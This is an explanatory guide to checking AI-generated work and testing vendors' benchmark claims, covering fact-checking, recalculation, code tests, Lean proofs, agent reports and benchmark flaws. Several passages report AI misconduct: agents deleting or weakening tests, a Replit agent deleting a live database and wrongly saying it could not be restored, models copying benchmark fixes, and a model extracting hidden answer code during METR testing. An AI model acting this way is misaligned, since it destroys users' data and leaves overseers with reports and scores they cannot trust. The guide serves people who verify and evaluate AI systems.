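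One question about an output can be easier to check than another. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, points out that checking whether code passes a particular test takes little effort, but checking whether it does everything its specification requires takes a lot. Routine work can also be hard to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) classes standard reports as work that a person must still review, because no automatic test can show that they are right.

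AI agents need checks during the work as well as at the end. An agent that gets each of 16 steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will complete all 16 correctly only 44% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculated that the best schedule for a 16-step image-editing task had a check at nearly every step if the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less, and far fewer checks as its reliability rose. The tiered rule would also require a check before any irreversible step, such as sending a payment.

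### Whether checking uses up the gain

Checking everything can take so long that AI saves no time. Suppose a summary takes 20 minutes to write by hand, while an AI system drafts it in two minutes and a careful check takes 15. Using AI then saves only three minutes per summary, less any time spent correcting errors. Frey, writing for Social Europe, calls the time spent checking a "verification tax". His evidence includes METR's finding that AI slowed developers down, which concerned early-2025 tools, but the point doesn't depend on that finding.

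Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI makes work cheaper to produce, the main limit on its value becomes how much of it people can check. In their economic model, the cost of verifying a task rises with the expert's wage and the time mistakes take to show, and falls with the expert's experience. A task is safe to hand over only if AI does it more cheaply than a person and verifying it costs less than the organisation is willing to pay. If AI is cheaper but verification costs too much, firms still have an incentive to use the output unchecked.

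This theory doesn't measure how much checking limits AI's value today. Cunningham expects AI to make checking easier too, and predicts that documents will come with a list of properties that several models have verified. The theory and Cunningham could each be right about different kinds of work. A model can quickly check whether a tax return follows a written rule, but it can't immediately tell whether a ten-year investment will succeed.

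*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

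People still commented on more changes in total because the number of changes grew so much. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the company could review a smaller share without an obvious loss of quality. But some defects never lead to a reversal, and some problems may take years to appear. The company's experience supports checking selectively, but it doesn't show that the company checked the right changes.

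Ahuja's test measured how much work selective checking might save. It covered six kinds of document work with four AI models, and aimed to leave errors in no more than 1% of the extracted facts and other items. When the tools gave no confidence ratings, reviewers had to check everything. When the tools cited sources and rated their confidence in each item, reviewers had to check only the 49% of items with the lowest ratings. In the example above, this would raise the saving from three minutes per summary to more than ten.

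However, errors exceeded the 1% limit in three of the 20 combinations of model and task that Ahuja tested this way. Having the AI check its own work reduced the share needing review to 44%, but it took nearly twice as long, and errors exceeded the limit in four of 20 combinations. When the tools summarised real fund documents, their confidence ratings were almost useless for telling right claims from wrong ones. An organisation should therefore test confidence ratings on each kind of work before using them to decide what to leave unchecked.

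### When the error rate is unknown

The formulas require an error rate, which people often don't have. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), for example, assumes the AI's accuracy is known when working out which cases to pass to a person. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much to it, while those who underestimate it do work by hand that they could have delegated.

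But the insurer only needs to know whether the error rate is above or below 4.3%, the rate at which checking every summary breaks even. It can start by checking every summary thoroughly, which also provides the data to estimate the rate. After 60 checks with no errors, the upper limit on the rate is 4.9%, so it should continue. After 69, the limit falls below 4.3%, and it can reasonably switch to sampling. This works only for ordinary errors. No practical sample will reveal the rate of a one-in-a-million disaster, so the tiered rule requires a full check wherever an error would be severe, however reliable the system has seemed.

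The detection rate is often unknown too, but an organisation can measure it by secretly adding known errors to a reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, and someone must remove any she misses. If she catches 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 88%. Even at 46%, her checks would be worth their cost to the insurer, which breaks even at a detection rate of about 30% when a tenth of the summaries are wrong.

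## How to check text, calculations, code and proofs

How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how she checks. If she only rereads a summary to see whether it sounds right, she will probably miss an invented figure that she would have caught by checking it against the source. Text, calculations, code, proofs and reports of finished work each need a different check, and no check catches every error.

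### Text

To check a piece of text:

1. Split it into single claims, each of which could be true or false independently. "The company, founded in 1998, doubled its profits last year" makes two.
2. Look up each source. Open the link, or search for the book or court case in a catalogue or legal database. Asking the chatbot whether the source is real isn't a check.
3. Find the passage that should support the claim. Compare names, numbers and quotations with it, and make sure that it isn't out of date.
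4. Leave the source and search for what other people have published about the claim and about the source itself.
5. Reread the whole text and ask what it leaves out.

If there isn't time to check every claim, it's best to start with those that would change a decision if they were wrong. A claim without a source goes straight to the fourth step.

Looking up the source catches invented citations, such as the six nonexistent cases in the court brief mentioned earlier. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI made up, which contained several hundred cases by late 2025. The database can't show what share of filings contain invented citations, because it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Consultants have made the same mistake. According to an opinion article in the Observer, Deloitte reportedly gave the Australian government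 a partial refund in 2025 for a report with nonexistent sources and a made-up quotation from a judgment.

A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study of this problem by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four AI assistants gave to 30 news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

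| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, since the other three assistants averaged 18%. The journalists may also have been strict, since they knew they were rating AI and worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for an audience. The study didn't test articles written by people in the same way, so it can't show whether the assistants did worse than journalists.

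The answers date from May and June 2025, and assistants have changed a lot since then. They were already improving: BBC journalists found a significant problem in 37% of answers, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page about the study, mentions plans to repeat it on a rolling basis. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results.

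Chatbots have done better in later tests, but those tests used different questions, so they can't show how much the 45% figure has changed. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The chatbots were usually right, but some of their answers changed from day to day, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Several correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on other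 days. A reviewer who has checked one answer therefore can't assume that a colleague who asks the same question the next day will get the same answer.

The fourth step, searching beyond the source, is called lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and judged it by its content and appearance, so polished sites could mislead them. The fact-checkers soon left the page to find out who was behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time. Lateral reading should also help people check AI-written text.

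Lateral reading is especially useful for official rules, which people can usually look up on a government website. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test in which the Open Data Institute checked AI answers to more than 22,000 prompts against official British sources. Many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer. One small model wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

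Few people seem to open the sources that chatbots cite. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 survey in which only 4% of respondents always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. These percentages cover all respondents, so part of the gap may be because few people get news from chatbots.

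### A worked example

In June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's own reporting where possible. The EBU report takes Gemini's short answer apart. It made four main claims:

| Claim in Gemini's answer | What a check finds |
|---|---|
| According to a Radio France segment, Musk allegedly gave a Nazi salute. | The link leads to a video from another news organisation, The Telegraph, with none of this information. The segment exists, but it is satire. |
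| The segment called the gesture "very explicit" and said it was no "Nazi hello". | The transcript has similar words, but Gemini changed the quotation and added to it. |
| A Wikipedia page lists an accusation that he gave the salute at Donald Trump's inauguration rally. | Gemini gave no link, so the reader has to find the page. |
| The same page describes the gesture as one of Musk's appeals to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists. | Wikipedia's editors attribute this view to "some media outlets" and cite an article in Le Monde, which is behind a paywall. Gemini left out the attribution. |

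A search for other coverage would have found the missing context. Musk dismissed the accusation, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, called the gesture awkward rather than a Nazi salute. Some historians of fascism thought it was a Nazi salute. A reviewer could keep Gemini's third claim after adding a link, but would have to rewrite the rest and say that people disagreed about what the gesture meant.

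Text can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, warns that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend credibility to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement. The Observer article gives market research examples, including a survey that reached the wrong customers and a report that treats 40 people as a whole market segment. The numbers in such a report may all match their sources, so only someone who understands the method will find the problem.

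### Calculations

A reviewer who repeats an AI's sum will find slips in the arithmetic, but not a mistake in the approach. It's better to reach the answer by another route:

1. Write down exactly what the number should measure, including the unit, the period and the people or things it covers.
2. Look up the inputs in their original source.
3. Work out the answer differently, for example by adding up the parts or working backwards from the result.
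4. Compare the answer with a rough estimate or a published total.

Suppose an AI reports that sales grew by 20%, from £4 million to £5 million. Working backwards shows that the claim is wrong, because £4 million plus 20% is only £4.8 million. The AI divided the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one, and the true growth is 25%.

Full Fact found an error that repeating the sum would have missed. It asked Gemini how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and Gemini once answered 12,210. Gemini had subtracted the July arrivals (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526). The subtraction is correct, but the total includes arrivals on 1 August, so the answer covers one day too many. Adding up the monthly figures from January to June would have exposed the error.

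A correct result doesn't prove that the steps leading to it are correct. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a language model predicted the output of short programs step by step and was almost always right, but some of its correct predictions followed a wrong step, such as a miscounted length. Anyone reusing a figure from the middle of a calculation should therefore check it separately.

Two methods of calculation that start from the same wrong input will give the same wrong answer. Recalculating also can't show whether the number is the right one for the decision. A hospital's average waiting time may be correct and still not show that a few patients waited for months.

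### Code

With code, a reviewer can decide what the program should do before seeing what the AI has written:

1. Using the specification, list what should happen with ordinary, extreme and invalid inputs.
2. Turn the list into tests, and make sure they fail when the feature is missing or broken.
3. Run them along with the project's existing tests, which may show that the change has broken something else.
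4. Read the code for problems that tests rarely reveal, such as a password stored in plain text or a shortcut that works only for the tested inputs.

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders over £100. A tester who works from that rule will try £99, £100 and £101, and expect a discount only at £101. If the AI's code gives the discount to orders of "£100 or more", the £100 test will fail. A reviewer who had read the code first might have assumed that "or more" was the shop's policy. Writing the tests first is a way of answering before seeing the AI's answer. That method had mixed results in the experiments on AI advice, so reviewers still need to read the code.

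If the AI wrote the tests too, the reviewer should check them against the specification before relying on them. An AI that got the discount rule wrong could easily write a test that requires a discount at £100.

Even good tests leave most inputs untried. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Testers can cover more ground by generating random inputs and checking a general property. For example, a sorted list should be in order and contain the same items as the original.

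Security fixes are particularly hard to test because a test that repeats one known attack could pass even if a slightly different attack still works. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* describes a 2026 study of AI-written fixes by researchers at the password manager company 1Password. In 49.3% of cases, the fix left open at least one way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved, and only 26% had neither problem nor any new security issue. The AI did significantly better when the researchers gave it proper background information, so these percentages don't apply to every use of AI to fix code.

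### Proofs

A mathematical proof can look convincing and still contain a gap that takes an expert weeks to find. When someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel automatically checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from those axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Readers can therefore check the proof without trusting the AI or following the argument.

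But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem stated in Lean matches its author's description in English. Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out the condition that the two numbers are prime, the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Anyone who heard only that "Goldbach's conjecture" had passed a Lean check would be misled into thinking the conjecture had been proved.

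Other mismatches are harder to notice. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so one can prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. A theorem can also be true but useless because it rests on an assumption that nothing satisfies, such as that a whole number is both even and odd.

A reader therefore still has some work to do:

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and put it into plain English without looking at the author's description.
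2. Compare this version with what the author claims to have proved.
3. Try the definitions on simple cases. For example, 7 should count as prime and 8 shouldn't.
4. Run the proof again, and have Lean list the axioms it uses. The list will reveal any extra assumptions and any steps that the author left unproved.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Next Web reports that OpenAI acknowledges the results without formal proofs could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Mathematicians will have to check those arguments line by line. At 20 hours per manuscript, checking all 722 this way would take one person about eight years. For manuscripts with a Lean proof, they can concentrate on the formal statement and whether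 the manuscript claims more than it does. They will also have to judge whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean can't check.

### Agents' reports of finished work

An AI agent usually ends a task by reporting what it did. A reviewer should treat this report as a claim and compare it with what actually changed. Suppose an agent reports that it moved 1,200 customer records to a new database and that all the tests passed. The reviewer can:

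1. Count the records in both databases, and compare a random sample in full.
2. Read the test log to see which tests ran, and on which version of the code.
3. Look for tests that the agent deleted or made easier to pass.
4. Look for changes that nobody requested, such as deleted files, new permissions or emails to customers.

The logs should come from the database and the other systems involved. If the agent can edit a log, the log is no more reliable than the agent's own report.

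Agents can wrongly report failure too. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, said an agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database and told him he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and restored it.

This check misses changes in systems that keep no records, or in places nobody thought to look. It is safer to limit what the agent can reach before it starts.

### Using one AI to check another

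These checks take time, and many people ask another AI instead. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a 2026 survey by the research company GWI, in which 36% of British business leaders said they cross-checked AI outputs with a different AI tool. Only 29% said they verified outputs most of the time, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on AI output that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The survey doesn't show whether cross-checking made such mistakes more or less common. GWI sells survey data, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they need more than AI.

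A second AI is less useful for checking the first if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors than others, but accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies.

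Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the questions. The 14,042 questions come from MMLU, a widely used test, and Gema and colleagues estimate that about 6% of its questions contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes, so it might explain part of their higher overlap.

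Other tests also suggest that models share errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000, and sometimes they all chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors probably lowered the vote's score, but weaker models may also have outvoted the best one.

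In an invented example of how shared errors affect a cross-check, two AI systems answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 90% right. In one case, their errors are unrelated. In the other, the second system is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
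|---|---|---|
| Agree on the right answer | 810 | 850 |
| Agree on a wrong answer | 3 | 30 |
| Disagree | 187 | 120 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

When the two systems share some errors, the cross-check still exposes 70 of the first system's 100 mistakes as disagreements, which a person can then settle. But the answers they agree on are wrong more than eight times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. A second AI is therefore a reasonable way to find doubtful answers, though its agreement is a poor reason to skip a full check when an error would be severe.

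Shared errors also distort test results when an AI does the grading. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

A second AI is more independent when it has evidence that the first one lacked, such as the original document or the result of running the code. Liu and Gao review research in which models generally failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Web search can provide such feedback. In NPR's test, chatbots with web search did better than ordinary search engines, and digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield considered these chatbots a good place to start investigating a claim.

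But the second AI may find bad evidence. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which models replaced their own correct answers with incorrect retrieved information more than 60% of the time. Two systems can also agree because they found the same false article. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. In one case, a Gemini model supported a false statement about King Charles with links to fake news articles.

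Liu and Gao's main experiment tested how language models use another tool's findings. The models looked for security flaws in 916 pairs of code functions, each with a flawed version and a corrected one. They also received notes from an automatic code analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, some models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Missing marks likewise misled the British mammography readers more than false marks did.

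Telling the model to treat the notes sceptically didn't reliably help. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then show it which notes had turned out to be false. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The result suggests a way to use a second AI to check text, although the experiment covered only code. A reviewer can give the AI one claim and its source at a time and ask for the exact sentence that supports the claim, instead of asking whether the whole report is accurate. She can then find that sentence in the source and read it herself.

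### When there is too much to check

Even a good procedure fails if claims arrive faster than people can check them. Google runs a "bug bounty" that pays outside researchers who find security flaws in its open-source software. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting most new reports (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027. In March, it had warned about a surge in AI-generated reports, some of which described imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

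Before Google did this, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their own bounty in January. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* reports that they had received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours.

The Observer article points out that writing a credible report of a flaw used to take about as much expertise as finding the flaw. AI has made reports much easier to write but no easier to check. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to check each report. If the share of valid reports falls from 20% to 2%, the average time spent per real flaw rises from five hours to 50.

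Closing a bounty turns away valid reports along with invalid ones, and AI is also helping people find more real flaws. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, after it started using an AI model to look for them around April. Google has limited the loss of valid reports by directing researchers to its other reward programmes.

A refundable deposit might discourage careless reports without shutting out good ones. If a valid report earns £1,000 and costs nothing to write, one with a 2% chance of being valid is worth £20 to the sender, so it pays to send as many as possible. With a £25 deposit that is lost if the report is invalid, the sender would lose money on average. A researcher with a 50% chance of being right would still expect to gain nearly £490. But a deposit could also put off beginners and people who can't afford to lose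 the money.

An organisation could also require evidence that a computer can check, such as a short program that triggers the flaw in a standard copy of the software. It could run each program automatically and reject the report if the program doesn't trigger the flaw. This would remove most imaginary bugs, but engineers would still have to judge how serious the real ones are, and the requirement could exclude flaws that are hard to trigger on demand. A manager who receives too many AI-written reports could similarly send back any that don't link each important claim to the passage that supports it.

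## Testing a developer's claim about performance

A reviewer who checks enough outputs eventually learns how good a system is. An evaluator often has to decide sooner, with little to go on except a score that the developer has published. Suppose a vendor announces that its new coding assistant solved 73% of the 500 tasks in a public benchmark, compared with 70% for the old version, and wants customers to pay more for it. A rigorous test of this claim has eight steps:

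1. State the claim so that a test could prove it wrong.
2. Ask whether the benchmark measures the ability you need.
3. Check the benchmark's answers, and whether the model could have seen them.
4. Fix the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and retries.
5. Decide in advance how to count failures and cheating.
6. Work out the margin of error.
7. Have somebody independent repeat the test.
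8. Measure results where people will actually use the system.

Mistakes at any of these steps can make a system look better or worse than it is, so an evaluator who looks only for exaggeration will miss the ones that understate its ability.

### Stating the claim

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the company's flagship model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". No test could refute this, because people disagree about how to measure intelligence or alignment. OpenAI also claims that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. This claim is testable, but only once someone specifies the model's settings, the set of games and the scoring rule.

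A customer could restate the coding vendor's claim as "with the settings we will use, the new version will fix at least five more of every 100 bugs in our software than the old version does". The customer should set the threshold, here five, at the smallest improvement that justifies the higher price.

### Whether the benchmark measures the ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and the experts counted even weak evidence, such as the designers' own suggestion that their tasks captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so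 these percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues give an example of a borrowed test that can mislead. No-calculator maths exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on them and still struggle with larger numbers.

Another way to examine validity is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two tests of reasoning should produce similar rankings, while a test of reasoning and a test of social bias should differ more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another. Tests of the same safety quality, such as refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly.

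One benchmark for social bias, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning instead. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. When scored for accuracy, BBQ ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

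Answer format also affected the rankings. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by an LLM judge, tended to rank models similarly. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

These comparisons can't settle what a benchmark measures. If one general ability raises scores on every test, reasoning and knowledge tests will rank models similarly even if each also measures something distinct. Safety tests may rank models differently because "safety" covers several qualities. The comparisons can also support a benchmark, as when tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) ranked models very differently from tests of refusing harmful requests, as their designers intended.

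*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything beyond a general ability to do well on tests. One standard method suggested they don't, because their scores rose and fell with scores on academic tests. With another, several underlying abilities predicted the benchmark scores slightly better than one overall index, but the single index did better under a different family of prediction methods. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a benchmark adds much to a general score just because its name mentions professional work.

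The coding assistant's customer can start by reading about 20 of the benchmark's tasks. If the tasks are small repairs to Python libraries and the customer maintains a large payroll system in another language, neither 73% nor 70% is much help in predicting how well the assistant will work on that system.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests used to grade the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

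In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.

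About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no fair solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already scored 80.9%, so faulty tests may have accounted for most of their apparent room for improvement. But OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, which helps find tests that reject correct fixes but is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones.

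OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and one by human engineers identified 249. This time the faults included tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

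The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No model could score much above 70% if all the broken tasks were impossible, so models must have passed some of them. Lax tests probably explain part of this. Models may also have guessed what the hidden tests required, or learned it in training.

Experts can miss errors in an answer key for years. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and other specialists checked. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, first estimated that about 5% of the problems had errors, based on a second review of some of them. A later Epoch AI analysis assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

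Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a higher final count. The update of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore made the models look less capable than they were. They affected comparisons between models less, because all the models had been tested on the same faulty problems.

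The coding vendor's two versions differ by only 15 tasks out of 500. In a benchmark with 82 faulty tasks, a gap of that size could arise without any real improvement. The customer can ask a programmer to read a random sample of the tasks the new version failed, to find tests that are too strict, and a random sample of those it passed, to find tests that are too lax.

### Contamination and copied answers

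Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI began to suspect it when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

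OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, each from a different developer, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited one problem's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

Such questioning can show that a model has seen a problem, but not how much that raised its score. A model that fails to recite a problem may still have learned from it. To estimate the effect, an evaluator can compare the model's score on the old problems with its score on similar ones written after its training ended. A much lower score on the new problems suggests contamination, if they are no harder than the old ones.

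A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' edit histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model. Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes came from the edit history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

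If the 63% figure applies to the whole benchmark, the model looked up fixes worth about 55 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could not look them up. Copying made the original score meaningless as a measure of skill, but the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks it copied fixes for on its own.

Keeping a benchmark private reduces the risk of contamination, but evaluators still have to ask who has access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This doesn't show that the company trained on them, but anyone comparing its models with a rival's should ask for scores on the problems OpenAI hasn't seen. The coding assistant's customer can more easily test it on recent bugs from the customer's own unpublished software, after deleting the fixes from the project's history.

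### The harness

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect a model's scores. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran the same model in two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

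| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did much better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

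Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, so it is useful for comparing developers. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which matters more to customers who will use those features.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, which Astra's score did not use. The fair comparison was with GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.7% on the same harness as Astra, which still leaves a very large improvement.

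The earlier model scored low partly because of the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the conversation grew too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support it.

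The percentages are also easy to misread. They compare the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline, so they aren't the share of games it solves. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The coding assistant's customer should ask whether both versions ran in the same harness, with the same tools and time limits. If the vendor improved the harness as well as the model, the gain may still be real, but only customers who get the new harness will benefit.

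### Counting failures and cheating

A developer can raise a score by giving an assistant several attempts at each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If an assistant has a 50% chance of solving each task and gets five independent attempts, it will succeed at least once on about 97% of tasks. That figure is misleading unless the customer can easily recognise which attempts succeeded.

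Leaving out failures has a similar effect. Suppose the new assistant ran out of time on 40 of the 500 tasks and solved 336 of the other 460. The vendor could report 73%, but the assistant solved only 67% of all the tasks. But if the evaluator's own server crashed during those 40 tasks, counting them as failures would be unfair, and the evaluator should run them again.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

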